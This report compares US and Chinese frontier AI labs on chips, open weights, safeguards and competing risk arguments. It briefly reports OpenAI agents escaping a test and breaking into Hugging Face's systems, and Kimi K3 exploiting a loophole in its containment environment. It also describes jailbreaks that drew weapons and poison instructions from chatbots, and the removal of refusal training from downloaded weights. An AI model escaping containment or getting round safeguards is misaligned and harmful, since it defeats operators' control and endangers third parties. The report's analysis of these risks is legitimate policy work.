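# Are US or Chinese Frontier AI Labs the Greater Safety Risk? Chips, Oversight and the Evidence

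## The labs, the risks and what a comparison has to measure

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Almost all of these labs are in the United States or China. People who study AI risk disagree about which country's labs are more likely to cause serious harm, for example through a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack or a system that its operators cannot stop. The American labs have stronger models and a larger supply of advanced chips, and they publish more safety work, but no comprehensive federal law governs them. The Chinese labs publish little about dangerous capabilities, often let anyone download their models, and work under binding state rules that mostly concern content and applications.

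These facts support different conclusions, because a stronger model can do more damage, while a weaker one with poor protections may do damage more often. To compare these risks, a reader first has to know who the labs are, which harm a speaker means, and exactly what the speaker is comparing.

### The labs

Among the American labs, OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes Claude. KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that they started the company because they feared OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, made the Llama models, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX later bought, makes Grok.

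OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that stay on servers the labs own or rent. Individuals pay for subscriptions. Businesses connect their own software to the model through an interface called an API and pay by the token (a short chunk of text). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, according to bdnews24's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Google and Meta can also pay for AI out of their advertising income.

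Four of the seven Chinese labs are young companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models) and MiniMax. The other three belong to internet conglomerates. Alibaba makes Qwen, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes Hunyuan. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* describes how Alibaba and Tencent cover part of their AI spending with cash from e-commerce and advertising. Among the startups, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found from job advertisements that Z.ai mostly hires people to sell to businesses, while MiniMax and Moonshot put more into marketing. Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) puts the overseas share of revenue at about 61% for MiniMax, above half for Kimi and around 40% for Z.ai, so a good part of any harm these models do could fall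 outside China.

Six of the Chinese firms (all but Tencent) together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* puts annualised AI revenue for September 2026 at about $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, and $4 billion for ByteDance, the largest of the six. These figures are rough, though no plausible correction would close a tenfold gap. Zhang puts DeepSeek at about $1 billion, while China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts it at half that. Epoch AI also points out that Anthropic books the full price of tokens it sells through cloud platforms, whereas OpenAI books only its own share.

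### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold everything the model has learned. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own computers, study and alter. Chinese labs release open-weight models far more often than American labs do, largely for commercial reasons. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese firms with tighter capital, less access to high-end computing power and a smaller home market, which compete through openness and low cost instead. Stanford HAI judges that state support has also played a substantial part.

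The national pattern has exceptions. Meta published the weights of Llama, and many Chinese labs built their first models on it. Open weights can also come with conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million.

When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses most of its view of how people use the model. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and began selling access to the model the same day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. By 15 September, Zhang reports, 26 other companies were selling it there, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter had dropped from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives an estimated 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models. Zhang treats this as a problem of pricing power, but it is also a safety problem, because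 a developer can only filter and monitor traffic that passes through its own servers.

### What the chips do

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Language models need such chips because nearly all of their computation is multiplying very large tables of numbers.

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a piece of text. The computer compares the prediction with the real token, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats the process. For a frontier model, this takes trillions of tokens and thousands of linked GPUs running for weeks or months. In the next stage, post-training, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and the computer adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt went. In *Why the US May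 Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026.

Running a finished model doesn't change its weights, but the chips must repeat the calculation for every token of every answer, so the need for chips grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. On 16 November 2026, after use of one of its models had quadrupled in two months, DeepSeek began capping conversation length and daily use for free users to keep computing power for paying customers. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* attributes the cap to a shortage of chips and data centres.

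A lab with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving its current one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) stresses that this leaves fewer chips for experiments. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

One way around the shortage is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers that another, usually stronger, model gives to a large number of questions. The technique is standard across the industry. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese labs of using it on American models without permission, and Beijing rejected the charge, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

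### Safeguards

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. Some are built into the weights during post-training, when the lab teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that scan questions and answers, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts and close them. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these measures, such as a forbidden request disguised as a scene from a novel.

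Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its refusal training with the weights, but can remove it with further training. The download does not include the developer's filters and account checks. A company that hosts the model may or may not add its own.

### Four kinds of harm

The first is misuse, in which a criminal or a hostile state uses a model to help with an attack. According to The Korea Times, Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, wrote in an article that AI could make it easier to find software weaknesses and turn them into weapons, and he named the American models Claude and GPT as examples.

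Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. This can happen without an attacker. The danger grows with the system's ability and the freedom its operators give it. It can arise inside a lab months before the public hears of the model, so a comparison that covers only released products will miss it.

A lab's own government can also cause harm by using the model for surveillance, propaganda or repression. Filters and refusal training do little to prevent this when the state is the customer or can give the lab orders, so the only checks are laws, courts and the lab's willingness to refuse.

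Another risk is everyday harm to users, such as wrong medical advice, leaked conversations, or a companion chatbot that leaves a lonely person worse off. Each case is small compared with a catastrophe, but a very large number of people are exposed. Zhang puts ChatGPT at about 900 million weekly users and ByteDance's Doubao at about 380 million monthly users.

A lab can do badly on one of these and well on another, sometimes because of a single decision. If a hospital in Brazil downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it on its own machines, cut off from the internet, the developer never receives patients' conversations and so can't pass them to the Chinese government. But a criminal can download the same model and strip out the refusals. The developer of a closed American model can shut out the criminal, but it also holds users' conversations, which an American agency might one day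 demand. Which of the two labs is more dangerous therefore depends on which harm is being compared.

### Models, labs and countries

People also mix up three comparisons. The narrowest compares one model with another on the same test. Its results are the cleanest, but they go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026 and ninth by September, as newer models came out.

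A comparison between labs has to cover unreleased models as well as released ones, each lab's security against theft, how closely it monitors its customers, and what it does after it finds a problem. Two labs could sell equally capable models and still pose very different risks because only one of them monitors how customers use its models.

Averages can mislead in a comparison of national industries, because one careless lab may be enough to cause a disaster. The same country could have both the most careful lab in the world and the most reckless. The comparison should also include companies that host other firms' open-weight models.

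Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, shows how easily debates about who is winning confuse these levels. People cite China's electricity supply, about twice that of the United States, or its large pool of engineers as signs that Chinese models are about to catch up. Qian answers that electricity cannot replace missing chips, and that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian also sets aside the spread of Chinese models among users as having little to do with progress at the frontier. That is reasonable when asking who is ahead, but the spread of models matters when assessing harm, because a weaker model in wide use gives more people the chance to misuse it.

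The period a comparison covers matters as much as the level of risk it finds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American labs can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. His argument is about systems that do not exist yet, while a bank worried about fraud committed with today's chatbots is asking about systems already on sale. The gap between the countries is also partly one of time. On Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the hacking ability that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Two people can agree on all these facts and still rank the labs in opposite orders because one is thinking of this year and the other of 2029.

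### A simple decomposition

A rough formula helps to keep the arguments apart:

**risk = chance that the system is able to do the harm × chance that safeguards fail × size of the loss, summed over models and users**

Access to chips mainly affects the first factor, because more compute makes models more capable. Oversight, by a government or by the lab itself, mainly affects the second. The third can be enormous. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

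The numbers in this example are invented. There is one model from each lab and one user, and the loss is the same size for either model, set at 1.

| | Able to do the harm | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A: strong model, good safeguards | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Lab B: weaker model, poor safeguards | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| Lab B with fewer chips | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.015 |

Lab B starts out as the more dangerous lab, although its model is only a quarter as likely as A's to be able to do the harm. If a loss of chips cuts that probability, B's first factor, to 0.03, A becomes the more dangerous lab. The two risks are equal if B's first factor is 0.04, or if B keeps its model as it is and cuts the failure rate of its safeguards from 0.50 to 0.40. The amount of damage can outweigh all these differences. If A's stronger model could do twice the damage, A's risk would be 0.040,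 well above B's in either row.

The formula has several flaws, the worst of which is that it treats the factors as independent. Labs also use chips to run filters and safety tests, so a lab that loses chips may protect its models less well. If Fortune is right that scarce compute helps push Chinese firms towards open release, a chip shortage could lower the first factor and raise the second. Suppose lab B, down to 0.03 on ability, publishes its weights and its safeguards now fail 70% of the time. Its risk is 0.021, which again makes it the more dangerous lab.

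Adding up over users is also a problem because most users never attempt anything harmful, and the formula has no term for whether anyone tries. The failures are not independent either, since a jailbreak that one person finds and posts online may work for everyone.

Nobody has measured the factors. Labs and institutes test whether a model can do certain dangerous tasks and how often it refuses, but those scores don't measure the chance of a real attack. The two invented labs differ by 0.005, and the uncertainty about any real lab's numbers would be many times larger, so the formula cannot rank actual companies. It can clarify what someone is claiming. For example, a person who says that chip controls make Chinese labs safer is talking about the first factor, and still has to say what happens to the second.

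## Three views on which country's labs are more dangerous

Most people who compare the two countries' labs take one of three positions. Some think Chinese labs are the greater danger, some think American labs are, and others think a lab's nationality is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Critics of Chinese labs talk mostly about safeguards that fail, while critics of American labs focus on what the models can do. The third group blames the rivalry between the two countries, which they think makes labs on both sides less careful.

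Few people fully accept any of these views. Dario Amodei, for example, is the source of one premise in the case against Chinese labs, but his own company appears in the case against American labs.

### Chinese labs are the greater danger

This case comes mostly from people who study Chinese politics or US national security. Its premises are:

1. Chinese labs test their models for dangerous abilities less than American labs do, publish less about the results, and release models with weaker safeguards.
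2. They often publish a model's weights, and nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.
3. The Chinese state can hide an accident, so other countries may not hear of it in time to protect themselves.
4. The state can direct the technology towards military, intelligence and political ends, and a Chinese lab can't realistically refuse.
5. Chinese models are close enough to the frontier for all this to cause serious harm.

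The China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and politics, argues for the first premise in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an essay from late 2025. It replies to an opinion article in *Nature* that praised China as the world's leader in AI governance. The project's staff had got chatbots from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give instructions for making weapons and poisons, in Alibaba's case with a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. They argue that China, despite its many AI rules, does worse on this than a country with almost none because Beijing's rules serve other goals first.

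As evidence of those goals, Lingua Sinica cites the AI plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in 2017. The plan put a stronger international position first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. Local officials also have reasons to hurry. The State Council wanted AI to reach 70% of society and the economy within two years, and provincial governments have a long record of ignoring safety and environmental rules when Beijing demands growth.

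The essay's most recent example is Hello Auto, a self-driving car company that announced plans for 70,000 vehicles by 2027. About six months after the company started, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in a city in Hunan. But a car accident is weak evidence about DeepSeek or Alibaba. Direct evidence for the premise would be a case in which Chinese officials knew a model was dangerous and let its developer release it anyway.

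The claim about testing and disclosure is also quickly becoming outdated. Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. The column then lists what Chinese labs did in the weeks before it was published on 1 December. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's tests and known risks) for its Hy4 model, which included outside evaluators' tests for the most severe risks. No other major Chinese AI company had done that before. DeepSeek hired an outside group to check whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

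Thorbecke doubts that this will be enough, and a few good weeks don't show a lasting change. But the 3.6% figure reflects the labs as they were last summer, so it can't by itself show what they are like now.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, but people disagree about how much harm follows from it, which depends on what the downloaded models can do. A related argument in Just Security, a website on law and national security, is that a Chinese lab that uses distillation to copy abilities from an American model gets them without doing the safety work that went into the original. This could endanger the public only if the copy also had weaker protections, which testers can check. Chinese labs' release policies are also changing. Thorbecke reports that Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of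 its latest flagship model closed.

Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, supports the third premise but does not hold the view as a whole. She thinks that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but refuses to accept that China's own progress is the problem. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the only thing she suggests might persuade the government to restrict open weights is a major security incident. But China's conduct over COVID-19 suggests that it would exclude outsiders after such an incident and not share what had happened.

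She argues that covering up an accident would keep other labs from learning how to prevent another, though it wouldn't make the first one more likely. If the model's weights were already public, people abroad would be running the same model without knowing it was faulty.

Amodei's view supports the fourth premise. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters in reporting his view that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten US national security. Just Security raises the more specific concern that abilities copied from American models could end up in Chinese weapons and intelligence systems through what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, a strategy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations.

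This fear is largely separate from concern about carelessness. If Chinese labs tested every model thoroughly, their models would be more reliable and so more useful to an army. A person can therefore welcome Tencent's system card and still agree with Amodei. Likewise, someone who trusts the Chinese government completely might still worry that a criminal will download Kimi and strip out its refusals. People who list all these premises together are often combining two separate fears, and a policy that eases one may not ease the other.

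Opponents reject the fourth premise's gloomy reading of state power. Thorbecke argues that Beijing is obsessed with control and so has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked, even while its officials dismiss American warnings as fearmongering. Hengesbaugh makes a similar case in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, citing state security minister Chen Yixin's call for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI. Their argument is a good one about loss of control, but it does not ease concerns about surveillance or military use, because a party that firmly controls AI can use it more effectively against its critics.

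The argument produces a ranking only if the fifth premise holds. Weak safeguards are a minor problem on a model that can do little harm, and people who fear American labs more think this roughly describes Chinese models for the gravest risks.

### American labs are the greater danger

One of the people to raise that possibility is Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks". Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, an earlier column, quotes him as an example of how unhelpful the debate has become. It is certainly odd safety advice. But Xu shares his starting point with the critics of American labs, whose argument runs as follows:

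1. The worst dangers appear first in the most capable systems.
2. American labs have the chips to build those systems, and Chinese labs do not.
3. No federal law obliges American labs to make them safe.
4. The gravest known incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, involved American models.
5. Chinese labs advance largely by learning from American models, so slowing the American labs would slow the Chinese ones too.

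Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It reprints an article that a scholar of technology and international relations wrote in September 2026 for The Conversation, where academics write for general readers. The scholar was responding to Donald Trump, who had posted on 21 September that whoever wins AI wins, named China as the main threat to an American victory, and then told the United Nations that he rejected any global scheme to control the technology. The scholar accepts that a Chinese lead would be an alarming setback for the United States, but thinks an unregulated American industry is a greater threat to the country than a surge in Chinese AI ability.

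One of the scholar's reasons is that America's adversaries already use American models. On 10 September, Anthropic reported that foreign users, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Five of the report's case studies concerned uses that could support biological weapons. Google found that people linked to those three countries and North Korea had attempted similar things with Gemini. The scholar also points to recent cases of AI "going rogue" and to how quickly new models are becoming more powerful.

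This reasoning weakens the usual picture of a race, in which each side's AI serves its own side. If a Russian hacker can rent an American model, improving that model may also make the hacker more capable. The size of this effect depends on how many such users the labs catch. Anthropic's report describes cases the company found and stopped, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed.

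For the other main argument, the scholar borrows an analogy from Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan says China relies on distillation because it is short of computing power, with about a tenth of the American total by his estimate. Because Chinese labs learn from American models, their pace is tied to the American pace, like a water skier behind a speedboat. Chinese labs would slow down or speed up along with American ones, so racing ahead does not guarantee a longer lead.

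The analogy makes the trade look easier than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American and Chinese labs each add 10 points of capability a year, and that the Chinese labs get 8 of theirs from copying American advances and 2 from their own work. If a new law halves the American pace to 5, copying brings the Chinese labs only 4 points, and with their own 2 they add 6, a 40% drop. China has slowed, as the scholar predicts, but it now gains a point a year on the United States, as Trump fears. The lead would stay the same only if Chinese labs got all their progress from copying, the way a skier gets all their speed from the rope.

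The effect would also take time, because Chinese labs could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they caught up with them. But a law that delayed the release of new models would hold Chinese labs back even if American labs kept training them, since outsiders cannot distil a model that has not been released.

So Trump and the scholar could both be right about what would happen and still disagree about what to do. People who mainly fear what AI will soon be able to do, whoever builds it, should want both countries to slow down even if the gap between them narrows, while people who mainly fear China having the strongest systems should not want a slowdown that narrows the gap.

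Trump's allies and some of his opponents take the second position. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, which attacks the idea of a race, collects their statements. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Senator Ted Cruz wants the United States to out-innovate China without European-style rules, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. They are comparing the two countries' power, so their argument doesn't require DeepSeek to be more careless than OpenAI. An American law that made every model safer would still worry them if the United States lost its lead as a result.

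Finally, the scholar argues that China would not refuse to cooperate. Beijing issued its first major AI rules in 2021, Xi Jinping called for strong regulation at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Security Council in September for a governance framework that all countries could agree on. Analysts at the China Media Project interpret similar conduct as a bid for status. Speeches can't settle which interpretation is right, and a better test would be whether China accepts a limit that holds back its own labs.

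The legal premise is easier to check. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, confirms that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to address this have stalled in Congress. Trump answers in a post that his administration already has enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* quotes the post and objects that no federal AI regulation exists. General laws against hacking or fraud do apply to AI companies, but mostly after someone has been harmed. Critics of the labs want a duty that applies before a release, and it's hard to see how a capable president could replace that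 duty if the labs don't have to tell him what they have built.

Trump's position has changed little since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, reports that Trump was considering controls after the breach but also cited the need to stay ahead of China. The activist group Fight for the Future told TechRadar that technology lobbyists had used China as a "boogeyman" against regulation for more than a decade.

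The fourth premise is weaker than it looks because it covers only known incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs. If Chinese labs had similar incidents and did not disclose them, the public record would look the same. American labs may also find more incidents because they test more. Showing that American systems are more dangerous would require the same tests on models from both countries, or evidence about what happened inside Chinese labs. The record does establish that serious incidents can happen in labs that publish a lot of safety work, which is a reason not to judge a lab by its publications alone.

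### Nationality is the wrong measure

Thorbecke doesn't think the current record will last. In her earlier column, she notes that Chinese companies are putting far more resources into agents, and that even people in China without technical knowledge have been eager to try them. She argues that if agents are inherently riskier, Chinese ones will probably show worrying behaviour eventually. Early signs already include a test in which, according to the American firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in the closed environment meant to contain it.

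She stops short of saying that the two countries' labs are equally dangerous. Her complaint is that politicians in Washington use China as an excuse to do nothing. Others share parts of the argument, and put together it looks like this:

1. Labs within each country differ from one another in safety at least as much as the two countries differ on average.
2. Labs everywhere build similar systems by similar methods, so they will meet similar failures, a few months apart.
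3. Fear of falling behind leads companies and governments to put off precautions.
4. A serious accident would cross borders, whoever caused it.

If these claims are true, a government that wants to reduce the danger should regulate its own labs and try to ease the competition, without waiting to find out which country's labs are more dangerous.

The second premise is strongest when the American lead is short. If Chinese labs are at most a year behind, a Chinese model will probably be able to do within a year whatever an American model can do today. Anyone worried about the coming decade then has almost as much reason to worry about one country's labs as the other's. They can still think that Chinese labs are less careful now and should copy their American rivals' testing and safety policies. The short lead also gives American officials a reason to hope that Chinese labs adopt those policies.

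Thorbecke adds that each side sees very little of what the other is building. She cites Qian's argument that China is further along with self-improving AI than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. A ranking of the two countries on this point may therefore only reflect how well the person making it can follow each country's research literature.

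Nobody has properly shown the first premise. Thorbecke's list of recent steps by Chinese labs makes it plausible, since each lab did something different, but the list doesn't measure how much the labs differ in safety. Suppose an inspector marks three American labs 9, 7 and 2 out of 10 for safety, and three Chinese labs 6, 4 and 2. The best and worst American labs are 7 points apart, while the national averages, 6 and 4, are only 2 points apart. But the average American lab is still safer, so a customer who picks a lab at random should prefer the American group. Someone who fears that a single reckless lab will cause a catastrophe has no reason to prefer either group, because the worst lab in each country scores 2.

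The premise about competition is better supported. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told his department that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning an AI whose aims don't fully match those of its users. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. Chen quotes him as accepting the need for guardrails but warning that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security.

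In China, the pressure comes largely from domestic rivals. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of almost 1,000 large language models in the country, and thinks competition on this scale makes even Silicon Valley's pace look slow. If Trump and Xi signed a treaty, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic, and Moonshot with Alibaba. A treaty would therefore reduce the danger only if it also bound companies and gave inspectors a way to check compliance.

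Chinese experts in state media also argue that the competition is dangerous, which sounds neutral, but they portray the United States as the one competing. Chen quotes Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, who thinks Washington's fixation on containing China could push safety and long-term risk aside. He fears that a winner-takes-all approach will make common rules harder to write, and he objects to any governance that locks in an existing technological lead. Ma Jihua, a technology industry analyst, said that China was developing AI and the rules for it at the same time.

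Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media piece that draws on the Global Times, goes further. The Chinese experts in it regard the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to as partners in holding China back. They have a point about Amodei, who does want to preserve the American lead. But they assume that no American safety proposal could be sincere, so no such proposal could count as evidence against their view.

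The Chinese scholar Xiao makes a milder criticism in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao thinks Washington used to focus mainly on AI safety, meaning ethical risks and harm from algorithms, but has since moved towards strategic competition and control of technology. American officials still talk about safety, but increasingly as part of national security. If Xiao is right, Chinese officials will have trouble telling American measures meant for safety from attempts to contain China.

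The same distrust exists between American companies and their own public. Mint's *America versus China* cites analysts at the research firm PitchBook who see the AI companies' calls for safety as market tactics, because small open-weight startups would find audits and other rules harder to afford. Mint's writer asks whether rivalry has put the world in a "doom spiral" but, as critics of the contest often do, ends up favoring one side, concluding that the United States should lead on the rules because democracies will almost surely write better ones.

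Opponents of this third view do not expect the other side to hold back too, so they think a country that slows down loses. Alvin Wang Graylin, the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, disagrees and calls the idea that China would race on while America slowed "complete BS". Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose agreed limits altogether. Their argument starts from AI's potential to increase a state's power, which they say is why both countries are investing so heavily.

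There is little evidence so far to support the optimists. Tsinghua CISS (2025), an essay from a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes repeated conferences where scientists and officials agree on the shared risks, sign a declaration and go back to competing afterwards. Trump and Xi did agree in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but such a channel is used only after something has gone wrong. Thorbecke also recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis.

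She would put more effort into direct exchanges between companies and researchers, and in her December column she relies on self-interest to drive them. The Communist Party doesn't want machines it can't control, and American companies can't please investors with products that are too dangerous to sell. Self-interest may be enough to get labs to share test methods, since they give up almost nothing by doing so, but it is probably not enough to get them to slow down, because a lab that does could lose its place at the frontier.

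### The disputed points

Seven factual questions separate these views:

1. Capability: how many months do Chinese models trail, and on which tasks? A lag of a few months would support the fifth premise against Chinese labs and also the claim that nationality matters little. A lag of years would strengthen the case that the danger is mainly American.
2. Chips: will a shortage of computing power keep Chinese labs behind, or will they find ways around it? It also matters whether the shortage makes them safer or less safe on balance.
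3. Testing: which labs look for dangerous capabilities before a release, let outsiders check the results and publish them? If the recent steps by Tencent and others turn into routine, critics of Chinese labs lose much of their first premise.
4. Behaviour: when testers give models from both countries the same tasks, which of them help with attacks, deceive their users or break out of the test environment? Same-test results would show whether the American incidents reflect more dangerous systems or just more disclosure.
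5. Open weights: how much can a criminal do with a downloaded model that he couldn't do with a closed one? The answer also depends on how soon open models reach abilities that their developers would want to take back.
6. Oversight: can either government learn of a dangerous model before its release and stop it?
7. Government use: what could each state do with its labs' models, and could a lab refuse? Amodei's argument needs a large difference between the two countries here, and it would survive even if Chinese labs became the most careful in the world.

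## How far Chinese labs trail in chips and in capability

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese labs, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Other researchers get different numbers for both gaps, mostly because they count different things.

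### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022) that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. This unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. To get these shares, Epoch AI estimated each chipmaker's sales and used company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates to divide them among buyers. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

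Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes another estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, in which 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Institute for Progress puts the American share at roughly 75%. Customs records may also include some smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

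Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted in cases described by indictments and press investigations, and scales that number up to account for undetected cases. This gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by how much each probably sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. Chinese companies openly own another 5%, which brings China's share to roughly 8%.

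The smuggling figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the share of diverted chips that investigators find. Epoch AI assumes 25% but allows for 10% to 80%, so its estimate of the total ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Rented chips are even harder to count because they are in other countries and belong to someone else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, added them to the chips inside China and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk piece used demand to reach almost the same number. It estimated that China's known AI workloads need about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment. But its own range for that share is 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.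 The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker support for the 2.8 million figure than it looks.

IFP's more recent figure is 4.6 million, including about 1 million that Chinese users rent abroad. Before a US rule of November 2026 restricted such rentals, IFP forecast that the total would reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million of it rented. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports IFP's breakdown of the supply as nearly a quarter rented and a fifth smuggled, which leaves a little over half that China makes or imports legally.

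Legal chip imports have nearly stopped, this time because of Beijing. Washington approved sales of some advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities blocked the purchases, as Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) explains. Nvidia supplied 55% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025 and Huawei 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese makers to supply nearly 90% in 2026, up from its December 2025 forecast of about half. A larger domestic share doesn't mean more chips in total, because Chinese makers would have to replace about 2.4 million American chips just to keep the total level.

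### Huawei against Nvidia

Whether they can do that depends mostly on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates the two companies' output for 2026 and compares their chips on paper:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed, in thousand trillion 4-bit operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
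| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Chips joined in one high-speed system | 384 | 72 |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Using assumptions that favour Huawei, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4% for 2026, down from 5% in 2025 and falling to 2% in 2027. Another American supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

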